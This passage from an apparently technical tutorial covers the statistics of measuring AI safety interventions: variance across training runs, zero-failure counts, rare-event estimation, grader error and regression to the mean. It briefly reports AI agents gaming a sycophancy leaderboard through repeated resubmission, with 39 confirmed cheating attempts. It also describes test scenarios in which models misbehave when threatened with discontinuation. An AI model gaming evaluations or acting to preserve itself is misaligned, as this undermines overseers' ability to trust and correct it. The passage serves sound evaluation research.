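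Variation of this size can easily add more uncertainty than sampling error does. In context B, the 8-point drop has a standard error of 1.6 points if we count only sampling error in the outputs. Suppose failure rates also vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is near the high end of what Fraser and colleagues found. With one training run, the standard error becomes 3.4 points, and the 95% interval widens from 4.8–11.2 points to 1.3–14.7. Producing more outputs from the same model can't bring the standard error below 3 points. Splitting the same 1,000 outputs among five separately trained models lowers it to 2.1, with an interval of 3.9–12.1.

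In the hierarchical model, this means adding a term for each run, so the log-odds of failure for run r in context j become a_j + d_j + u_r, where u_r is that run's difference from the average run. One run can have an unusually high failure rate in every context, so testing the same model in more contexts doesn't average out differences between runs. If some runs do well in one context and badly in another, the hierarchical model needs a separate term for each combination of run and context. When the baseline is also a fine-tuned model, such as one trained on the same data without the safety examples, it also needs repeated runs.

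Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they removed parts of their setup to see which ones mattered. Without a shared forum for results, for example, the agents' best sycophancy score fell from 23% to 17%. But each version had only one run, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than the gaps between versions, so the researchers call the results suggestive. Some of the agents learned to exploit this noise by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers confirmed 39 cheating attempts, 26 of which involved such resubmissions.

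## Handling zero counts and rare outputs

In the running example, 15 failures in 2,000 outputs were too few to show whether the intervention helped in ordinary use (A). If the baseline failure rate is lower, a test of the same size may produce no failures.

### How many outputs a comparison needs

A test has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. With independent outputs, each version of the model needs about

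7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

outputs. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the usual 5% rate of false alarms and 0.84 sets the power. Detecting a halving takes about 4,700 outputs per version at a baseline of 1%, 47,000 at 0.1% and 470,000 at 0.01%. In all three cases the test would produce about 47 failures without the intervention and 23 with it, so the real requirement is about 70 failures. Larger effects need less data. Detecting a 90% reduction from a baseline of 1% takes only about 1,100 outputs per version.

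Common safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% only 23% of the time, even with a one-sided test for improvement. The largest of the eight suites it reviews, with 2,100 prompts, would detect it 59% of the time.

When failures are this few, the choice of interval method for the absolute difference can change the conclusion. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tested how language models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases with an added response policy and 1 in 72 without it. The simple formula gives an interval of 0.01 to 13.9 percentage points around the difference of 6.9, which just excludes zero. The researchers used the Newcombe-Wilson method, which combines separate asymmetric intervals for each rate and gives −0.6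 to 15.7 points, which includes zero. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways the seven failures could have fallen between the two groups, gives P = 0.116. The researchers rightly treated the sixfold difference as a hypothesis to test and did not claim that the policy caused harm.

### When one count is zero

Suppose a model fails 3 times in 1,000 outputs without an intervention and never in 1,000 with it. The relative reduction is 100%, the odds ratio is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The standard error of the log odds ratio is also infinite, because its formula divides by the number of failures in each group.

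Logistic regression has the same problem, but less obviously. It looks for the coefficient that makes the data most probable. When there are no failures under the intervention, lowering the coefficient always makes the data slightly more probable, so no finite coefficient fits best. Statisticians call this separation. Some software stops searching anyway and reports a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error, which is easy to mistake for a valid estimate.

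The table shows what the usual remedies do with 3 failures against 0.

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 0 | none |
| Add 0.5 to each of the four counts | 0.14 | 0.007 to 2.8 |
| Exact interval | 0 | 0 to 2.4 |
| Weak prior | 0.14 | 0.007 to 1.4 |
| Penalized regression | 0.14 | 0.001 to 1.5 |

Adding 0.5 to each count is the easiest remedy, but the 0.5 is arbitrary. Adding 0.1 would give an odds ratio of 0.03, and adding 1 would give 0.25. The correction can also produce a false effect when the two groups differ in size. If a model has no failures in 1,000 outputs without the intervention and none in 10,000 with it, adding 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 0.10, which looks like a tenfold improvement.

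An exact interval avoids made-up counts. It includes every odds ratio under which a result at least as extreme as the observed one would not be too improbable. If the groups were the same size and the intervention had no effect, each of the three failures would be about equally likely to fall in either group, so all three would fall in the same group about a quarter of the time. When all the failures fall in one group, there must be at least six for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

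A weak prior makes absurd values unlikely. The one in the table gives 95% probability to odds ratios between 1/50 and 50. A tighter prior, with 95% between 1/7 and 7, would move the estimate from 0.14 to 0.40, so with this little data the prior largely determines the estimate. Partial pooling works similarly but estimates the prior from the other contexts.

Penalized regression keeps the estimate finite by subtracting from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows as the coefficient moves toward infinity. For a single two-by-two table, Firth's method, the best-known version, gives the same estimate as adding 0.5 to each count. Its advantage is that it also works when the regression includes other variables, such as the model or the language of the prompt.

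All four intervals include 1, so three failures against none is not good evidence that the intervention works, whichever remedy is used. For a single table, the raw counts with an exact interval are the clearest report. Penalties and priors are more useful in larger regressions, where one empty cell would otherwise make the whole fit unreliable.

### The rule of three

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. If 1,000 outputs contain no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%.

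Dividing this limit by the baseline gives a rough upper bound on the share of failures that remain. If the baseline is 10%, zero failures in 1,000 outputs means the intervention removed at least 97% of failures, but if the baseline is 0.3%, the same result is compatible with it having removed none. This calculation treats the baseline as known, which is reasonable if the baseline estimate rests on 100 failures but not if it rests on 3.

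*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful output, the exact interval for the failure rate always starts at zero. Such a sample can therefore put an upper limit on the failure rate, but it can't show whether the intervention is perfect or still leaves one failure in every million outputs.

### Three models that never failed

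*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) shows how zeros affect a comparison across many models. The researchers gave 30 models workplace tools and asked them to do plainly unethical things, such as filtering out job candidates with disabilities. Each model faced 108 scenarios in five languages and six versions with different social pressure, once with a neutral system prompt and once with a prompt telling it to refuse unethical requests. The ethical prompt, treated here as the intervention, lowered the pooled failure rate from 13.64% to 2.76%.

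The researchers also fitted a logistic regression in which each model had its own baseline and all models shared one prompt effect. They excluded Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which caused separation because they had no harmful outcomes under either prompt. For the other 27 models, the odds of failure were 11.47 times as high with the neutral prompt as with the ethical prompt (95% interval 6.54 to 20.10), equivalent to an odds ratio of 0.087 for the ethical prompt.

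The exclusion itself did little damage to that number. A model that never fails fits any odds ratio at all, provided its baseline is low enough, so it has no information to add about a shared one. Its effect on the other measures is easy to calculate:

| Measure | All 30 models | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 10.9 points | 12.1 points |
| Relative reduction | 80% | 80% |
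| Odds ratio from pooled rates | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The gap between 0.18 and 0.087 therefore comes mostly from pooling models with very different baselines, which moves an odds ratio toward 1. The exclusion mainly affects which models the result covers. An odds ratio of 0.087 applies to models that sometimes fail, so a developer whose model resembles the three excluded ones learns almost nothing from it.

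Each of the three models had no failures in 3,240 trials per prompt. If the trials were independent, the rule of three would put each model's failure rate below 0.1% under both prompts, so switching prompts would change it by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the trials reuse the same 108 scenarios. If only the scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 2.7%.

A zero can also mean that a model couldn't use the tools. Bonás and colleagues checked for this by pairing 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate tasks that needed the same operations. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 legitimate trials and did nothing harmful in the paired trials, so its zeros on at least those 11 requests reflect refusal rather than inability.

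### What a clean result can show about a halving

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* works out how far a test without failures should move someone's beliefs. It compares two hypotheses: the failure rate is still p0, or the intervention has halved it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

[(1 − p0) / (1 − p0/2)]^n.

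The new odds that nothing has changed are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. The number of prompts needed for a given ratio is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the logarithm of the expression in square brackets.

At a baseline failure rate of 1%, a tenfold update takes 458 prompts with no failures, so AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough. At 0.1%, 520 prompts with no failures give a likelihood ratio of only 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still put the chance that nothing had changed at 43%. A tenfold update would take 4,602 such prompts at that rate and 46,049 at 0.01%.

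By the same formula, a single failure can still be evidence that the intervention halved the failure rate. At a baseline rate of 1%, an unchanged model would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure favors the halving over no change by a factor of nearly 7. At 0.1%, one failure favors no change, but only by a factor of 1.5.

The update a developer needs before release depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer starting from even odds needs a hundredfold update, which takes 915 clean prompts at 1% but 92,097 at 0.01%.

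These numbers assume that the trials are approximately independent, but benchmark prompts often aren't, because many of them share templates. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts. At a rate of 1%, a clean result would then cut the odds by a factor of 2 instead of 14. The paper calls this correction a first approximation. It also warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

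Skilled attackers can make huge samples unnecessary if they succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it would instead break 85% of safe models, a failure cuts those odds by only a third. Estimating these shares requires reference models whose safety is already known, and the paper finds that laboratories rarely report them.

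If a result of zero failures favors a halving of the failure rate over no change, it favors a 99% reduction even more, so comparing only two hypotheses doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If nobody has measured p0, the result is evidence about the finished model but not about what the intervention did.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Plain sampling would take 100 million outputs to measure a failure rate of 0.01% to within about 1% of its value. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reached that precision with far fewer outputs on a set of mathematics problems by focusing its sampling on a small group of inputs that caused a disproportionate share of the errors. This result does not establish whether safety failures cluster in the same way.

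Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a failure is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n outputs almost always contains none. Such a sample can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one ten billion times smaller, so an intervention that achieved that reduction would appear to have done nothing. They compared estimation methods on very small models with random inputs, using over four billion samples to establish the true probabilities. With 65,536 model calls per estimate, the most accurate method was to search for inputs that produced the rare output and correct for the bias this introduced. Extrapolating from the model's internal activations was less accurate but still better than plain sampling.

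Since then, researchers have developed two approaches that apply more directly to safety tests. One extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts, and the other samples from a version of the model that fails more often.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Each prompt has its own probability of producing a failure, and a prompt that has never produced one may still do so once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for every prompt in a test set and keep the ten highest values. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. If the points lie on a line, extending the line predicts the highest failure probability in a much larger set of prompts.

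This could produce an effect size as follows. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. In an invented example, that factor is 0.67 without the intervention and 0.75 with it.

| Number of prompts | Highest failure probability, without the intervention | With the intervention | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
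| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | 0.56% | 0.12 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 12.9% | 2.1% | 0.16 |

The effect shrinks as deployment grows, which a single risk ratio from the test would not show. These ratios describe the worst prompt, not the average output. The method can also forecast the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment. The per-attempt hazard ratio is the better measure for that forecast, because the chances with and without the intervention both approach 100% as the number of outputs grows.

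Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, they used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. Forecasts were also accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled real answers.

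Errors of up to tenfold would hide a halving of the failure rate. Using the same prompts for both versions might cancel some of the error, but the paper doesn't test this. Its closest test used forecasts to decide which of two models would write the more effective attack prompts for a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, or 79% when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reasonably describes the method as suited to anticipating when rare failures might appear at scale, rather than to measuring one event precisely.

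The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the intervention would break that assumption for p1 but not for p0, so the forecast would overestimate the benefit.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling draws outputs from an altered model that fails often, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration. The weight is the probability of that exact output under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of outputs. Suppose half of 500 outputs from the altered model are failures, and each failure is 5,000 times less probable under the real model. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling directly from the real model would take about 10,000 outputs to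 produce one failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the altered model by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations as it writes. Across 313 harmful requests and five open models, their estimates generally agreed with those from sampling the unaltered model 10,000 times per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs.

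Their plain samples also show why such low rates matter for comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when giving their most probable answer. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an effect measured on one wording of each request may not hold for another.

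To estimate the effect size, researchers can weight the same sampled failures twice, once by their probabilities under the original model and once by their probabilities under the model after the intervention. The risk ratio is the second total divided by the first. However, the altered model used for sampling may rarely produce some kinds of failure that the model being measured still commits. If the sample misses these failures, the estimated failure rate will be too low but look precise. If this underestimation mainly affects the model after the intervention, the intervention will appear more effective than it is.

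Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by retraining the model to produce the rare event while penalizing changes that make the weights unstable. They tested the method on two small models and more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training. With 128 outputs per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is accurate enough to detect a thousandfold reduction but not a halving.

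### Using the fine-tuning itself

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure a fine-tune's effect on rare failures. It combines importance sampling with extrapolation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords or keys without leaking information through timing. Two thousand outputs from each version usually contained no failures, so they couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. With plain sampling, it took a few hundred thousand outputs to settle the question.

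For each possible next token, ALE computes how much fine-tuning changed the token's log-probability, then reverses that change and continues past the original model. On this scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1, the original is at 0, and models at higher values fail more often. The researchers use ungraded outputs to find a range where the logarithm of the failure rate should rise linearly, then grade 1,024 outputs at one point in that range. In the password example, that point was 4.5, and 124 of the outputs were failures. The token probabilities of those failures give the slope of the line, which the researchers extend back to 0 and −1.

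The two models are one step apart on that line, so the estimated log risk ratio is the slope with its sign reversed. A slope of 0.69 would mean that fine-tuning halved the failure rate. An error in counting the 124 failures would cancel out of this ratio, but a bend in the line would still affect it.

Of 41 estimated failure rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counts. An estimated effect compares two such rates, and their errors can cancel or add up. For four of the function-writing tasks, the published figures allow a comparison between an earlier and a later stage of fine-tuning. The estimated risk ratios are off by factors of about 1.1, 1.5, 1.6 and 3.8. In the worst case, direct counts give a reduction of 96.9% and ALE gives 99.2%, which implies about a quarter as many remaining failures as the direct counts do.

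In that worst case, importance sampling put the later model's failure rate at about one-eightieth of the true value, because none of that model's failing programs appeared among the amplified failures. ALE's line overestimated the same rate by only 31%. Importance sampling was more accurate than ALE's line on other tasks, where the amplified model reproduced nearly all the failing programs. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore report both estimates, and a large gap between them is a warning that at least one may be inaccurate.

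These methods require access to the models' weights or token probabilities. They also need a very accurate grader, because false alarms can easily outnumber real failures at these rates. The evidence for ALE comes from one model and short pieces of code. For now, the methods can show whether an intervention cut the rate of a rare failure by a factor of 10 or 100 more reliably than whether it halved the rate.

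## Removing false effects caused by grader error and prompt selection

A small rate of false alarms from the grader can hide most of an intervention's effect when real failures are rare. The choice of prompts can also make a useless intervention look effective.

### How grader errors distort each measure

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the grader will on average report

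observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

The observed rate equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p. Subtracting one observed rate from another cancels the first term, so the observed absolute difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, whatever the baseline. The relative reduction divides that difference by the observed baseline, which still includes false alarms, so grader error shrinks the relative reduction most when failures are rare. The table shows the running example with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, and gives the true values in parentheses.

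| Context | Observed failure rates | Absolute difference | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 1.94% → 1.47% | 0.47 points (0.5) | 24% (50%) | 0.75 (0.50) |
| B: pressured agent tasks | 19.8% → 12.3% | 7.5 points (8) | 38% (40%) | 0.57 (0.55) |
| C: adversarial prompts | 85.6% → 71.5% | 14.1 points (15) | 16% (17%) | 0.42 (0.33) |

About half of the outputs flagged in A without the intervention are false alarms, which the intervention can't remove. As a result, A now ranks below B by relative reduction. With the same grader and a baseline failure rate of 0.1%, an intervention that halved the failure rate would appear to reduce it by only 4%.

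Grader error distorts the odds ratio at both low and high failure rates. In C, the grader wrongly counts 45 of the 900 original failures as acceptable, along with only 99 outputs that really are acceptable. The intervention therefore appears to double the number of acceptable outputs, when it actually multiplies it by 2.5.

Graders of adversarial outputs can be much less accurate than this. The one chosen for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, partly because its developers preferred false alarms to misses. With those error rates, B's 40% reduction would look like 8% and C's 17% like 9%. The developers warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider the grader stable enough to compare systems with a fixed reference. It can rank systems correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them,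 but the ratio of a system's measured failure rate to the reference's would still be misleading. If the true failure rates were 10% for the system and 20% for the reference, the measured ratio would be 0.90 instead of 0.50.

### Correcting the rates

Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models used as graders. For the absolute difference, it is enough to divide the observed difference by TPR − FPR. For the risk ratio, the TPR cancels out, leaving

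risk ratio = (observed p1 − FPR) / (observed p0 − FPR).

A grader that misses some failures but never marks a correct response as a failure still gives the right risk ratio, provided it misses the same share of failures with and without the intervention.

The correction makes the estimates less precise. Even if testers knew both error rates exactly, the standard error of the absolute difference in A would be 0.62 points, compared with 0.39 for a perfect grader. Reducing it to 0.39 would take about 2.5 times as many outputs. In B, where false alarms matter less, the standard error rises only from 1.6 to 1.7 points.

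In practice, testers estimate the error rates from a sample that people have labeled, which adds more uncertainty. With m1 labeled failures and m0 labeled acceptable outputs, the formula that Lee and colleagues use gives each corrected rate a standard error of

√[ r(1 − r)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m1 + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m0 ] / (TPR − FPR),

where r is the observed rate, p is the corrected rate and n is the number of graded outputs. When p is small, nearly all the uncertainty from labeling comes from the last term, so people should mostly label acceptable outputs.

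People may need to label many acceptable outputs to estimate the FPR precisely enough. Suppose they label 200 from A and find that the grader wrongly flagged 2. The estimated FPR is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If the FPR were 0.5%, A's corrected relative reduction would be 33%. If it were 1.4%, the reduction would be 87%, and anything above 1.47% would give a negative corrected failure rate. Estimating the FPR to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 labels.

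At low baselines, it takes much less work to have people check every output the grader flags. In A, the grader flags about 34 of 2,000 outputs, and about 20 of those are false alarms. Removing the false alarms leaves only missed failures as a source of error, and these cancel from the risk ratio if the grader misses the same share of failures in both groups.

Sometimes the grader isn't worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough for the corrected result to beat using the same number of human labels directly on the test. By their formula, a grader that is right 95% of the time on both failures and non-failures does worse than human labels alone whenever the failure rate is below about 6%, even with unlimited graded outputs.

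### When the intervention changes the grader's errors

All of this assumes that the grader makes the same errors with and without the intervention. Suppose the intervention in B teaches the model to explain at length why a request is dangerous, and the grader then mistakes 10% of acceptable outputs for failures, up from 1%. The observed failure rate is then 20.2% with the intervention and 19.8% without it, so a real 40% reduction doesn't appear in the results.

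Grader error can also make the intervention look better than it is. If the intervention fixed no failures in B but made them subtler, so that the grader caught only 57% of them, the observed rate would fall from 19.8% to 12.2%. The grader reports almost the same drop when the intervention really works.

A grader can create a false difference between two systems even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems fail half the time and the grader classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet the observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. To produce these rates, the grader would have to catch 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flag 16% of its other outputs, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. They also cite a real case in which graders often mistook a safe behavior peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

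Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where correcting for grader error made a comparison less accurate. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and two larger models graded their reasoning without seeing the final answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. They marked only about 75% of Gemma's correct answers as correct, compared with 98% or 99% of Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the graders' error rates on Qwen's answers widened the false gap to 33 and 22 points.

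Using each model's own error rates removed the false certainty, but with one grader the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from the rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it using the grader's results on the full test, giving the grader less weight when it is unreliable. It got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, along with the difference between the models and its interval, and making a weaker claim when these values are poor. I expect few safety papers to have enough labels for this, which is a reason to collect them from both versions of the model from the start.

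Human checks of a grader are most useful when they report its errors separately for outputs produced with and without the intervention. *SARSteer* (2025) tests a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests. Annotators labeled 500 outputs without knowing which model or defense had produced them. The grader had flagged 43 of the 314 safe outputs and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. *SARSteer* infers that the true improvement is, if anything, larger than reported. This is correct if the grader's error rates were the same with and without the defense, and the reported absolute difference is then about 15% too small. But the published counts combine all conditions. If most of the 43 false alarms came from the undefended models, the measured baseline failure rate was too high and the improvement is overstated.

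### Incoherent answers that look unsafe

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that make graders misjudge its responses. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on ordinary tasks and then sent them 1,840 unsafe prompts. One task, ARC, consists of school science questions with one-letter answers. Fine-tuning on ARC raised Qwen-4B's failure rate from 27.0% to 48.7%, according to the grader Llama Guard.

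Many of the new "failures" were single-letter responses. The model had learned its exam format so thoroughly that it had lost the ability to answer and responded to dangerous requests with something like "C", which Llama Guard often labeled unsafe. The researchers consider "safe" the better label because a single letter doesn't help anyone do harm.

This grader error can also make a repair look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts fine-tuned weights to preserve safety training, lowered the measured rate from 48.7% to 4.5%, an apparent reduction of 91%. The researchers note that SafeLoRA also reduced incoherence on tasks like ARC, so some of that drop may have occurred because the grader could read the answers again.

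Other conclusions depended on the choice of benchmark or grader. Llama-8B, fine-tuned on math problems, ended up safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. For Llama-1B, fine-tuned on general instructions, the failure rate measured by Llama Guard fell during training, while the rate measured by a second grader rose. The second grader measured whether the model complied, and a model can comply with a risky request in a harmless way, so the two graders were partly measuring different things.

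Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another language model, alongside every safety result. High perplexity is a reason to read the outputs. Testers can also rewrite the safety prompts in the format the model being tested was trained on, such as multiple choice.

### Prompts chosen because the model failed on them

Choosing prompts by their results can create false effects even when the grader is perfect. Suppose B's 1,000 prompts include 200 hard ones, on which the model fails 80% of the time, and 800 easy ones, on which it fails 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 20%. In one run, the model fails on about 160 hard prompts and 40 easy ones, and the tester keeps those 200 as a test set.

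The original model's failure rate on this set is 100% by construction. If the tester runs the same model again with no intervention, it fails on 128 of the hard prompts and 2 of the easy ones, or 65% of the set. It also fails on 70 of the other 800 prompts, which had no failures in the first run.

This is regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme are usually less extreme the next time. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* points out that it is easy to mistake for the effect of a program when there is no comparison group. If an intervention multiplied every failure probability by 0.6, the rate on the selected prompts would be 39%. That looks like a 61% reduction from the original 100%, but the correct figure is 40%, measured from a fresh baseline of 65%.

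The tester can remove this false effect by discarding the outputs used for selection and running both versions of the model again on the chosen prompts. Selecting prompts based on several attempts also helps, much as *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests repeated measurements before treatment in pain trials. If the tester kept only prompts that failed in at least three of five attempts, the failure rate would fall from 82.5% in the selection runs to 79.6% in a new run, a false drop of 3 points instead of 35.

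Fresh runs don't remove every false effect of prompt selection, because a prompt may exploit a weakness specific to one model. Suppose two equally safe models each fail every time on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, but only half of the prompts that cause failures are the same for both. On a test set built from the first model's failures, the first model fails 100% of the time and the second 50%, no matter how many times the tests are repeated. Almost any retraining could produce such a gap. To separate it from the effect of safety training, developers can run the same prompts on a model retrained without the safety examples, or choose prompts using other models.

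### Circular analysis

The same problem arises when researchers rewrite a test until it produces failures, as Järviniemi and colleagues had to do. They warn against circular analysis, in which the way a test is created builds in the effect the test is supposed to measure. In their example, researchers write a scenario that includes a threat to discontinue the model, and revise it until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and misbehavior falls. This doesn't show that the model was protecting itself, because some fall is likely whatever they remove.

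Suppose the researchers write 20 drafts, each with one failure rate with the threat and another without it. Both rates are drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0% and 20%, so the threat has no effect on average. If the researchers keep the draft with the highest failure rate under threat, that rate will average about 19%, while the same draft without the threat will average 10%. More runs would confirm the gap, because it is real for that draft, but it isn't evidence about threats in general.

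The same error can occur when testers evaluate a safety instruction. If they revise a scenario until the model fails without the instruction and then add the instruction, they will mistake regression to the mean for an effect of the instruction.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested revisions on randomly sampled combinations of settings, and kept the revisions that raised the average failure rate across those combinations. A draft that happens to provoke failures is then no more likely to do so with the threat than without it. They also chose the models for these tests at random, so that the scenarios wouldn't be fitted to one model's weaknesses. They believe this protects their comparisons between factors, though they admit that it's hard to assess how well it works.

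### Why improvement seems to depend on the baseline

Researchers often plot the drop in failure rate in each context against the baseline failure rate to see whether an intervention works better when the baseline is high. This plot can show a strong relationship even when none exists.

Suppose 50 contexts all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the intervention does nothing. With 100 outputs per context, the observed rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. A context that starts at 13% will average 10% on the next run, so it will seem to improve by 3 points, while one that starts at 7% will seem to get 3 points worse. This noise alone produces a correlation of about 0.71 between baseline and improvement. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives the same figure with a minus sign, because it subtracts the earlier score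 from the later one.

Plotting improvement against baseline can create a false correlation because the baseline appears on both axes, a problem statisticians call mathematical coupling. A baseline that is too high by chance moves its point to the right and also raises the calculated improvement. In many trials, blood-pressure drugs seemed to work better in patients with very high pressure, but *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* reports that this pattern disappeared under more appropriate analysis.

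For an intervention that does nothing, the slope of the false relationship is

noise variance / (noise variance + true variance between contexts).

With 1,000 outputs per context and baselines as far apart as those of A, B and C, this is below 0.001 and hardly matters. But it is a serious problem when plotting individual prompts with a few outputs each, or many harm categories with similar failure rates.

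The simplest fix is to split the baseline outputs in half at random. One half gives the position on the horizontal axis, and the other gives the baseline for calculating the improvement. The two halves have independent errors, so the false relationship disappears. But noise on the horizontal axis still flattens any real relationship, so a weak slope doesn't show that the baseline is irrelevant.

Plotting p1 against p0 also keeps the errors separate if the outputs are independent, but noise in p0 still flattens the slope. On the log-odds scale, an intervention with the same odds ratio at every baseline should give a slope of 1, so the flattening makes it seem to work better at higher baselines.

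A joint model deals with both problems by treating the two true rates in each context as unknown. It describes how the true rates are related and how far the observed rates may stray from them. The hierarchical logistic model used for combining contexts becomes a joint model if it gives the baselines their own distribution and estimates their correlation with the effects.

*Measurement errors in control risk regression* (Guolo, 2021) compared several corrections on simulated medical trials. Joint models that assumed a distribution for the true baselines did better when the trials differed greatly, while methods without that assumption did better when there were few trials and they differed little. A simulation method called SIMEX performed satisfactorily throughout. It adds extra noise to the data, records how the slope changes as the noise grows, and extends that trend back to estimate the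 slope with no noise.

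## Reporting an effect and checking a published claim

Medicine has a standard for reporting a yes-or-no outcome, and most of it carries over to AI tests. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the main reporting standard for randomized trials, recommends reporting the number of participants and the result in each group, plus an absolute and a relative effect, both with intervals, because neither effect alone is a complete description. One of its examples reports 429 bad outcomes among 1,344 patients (31.9%) against 514 among 1,346 (38.2%), a risk ratio of 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) and a difference of 6.3 percentage points (2.7 to 9.9). Readers can calculate every other measure from those counts.

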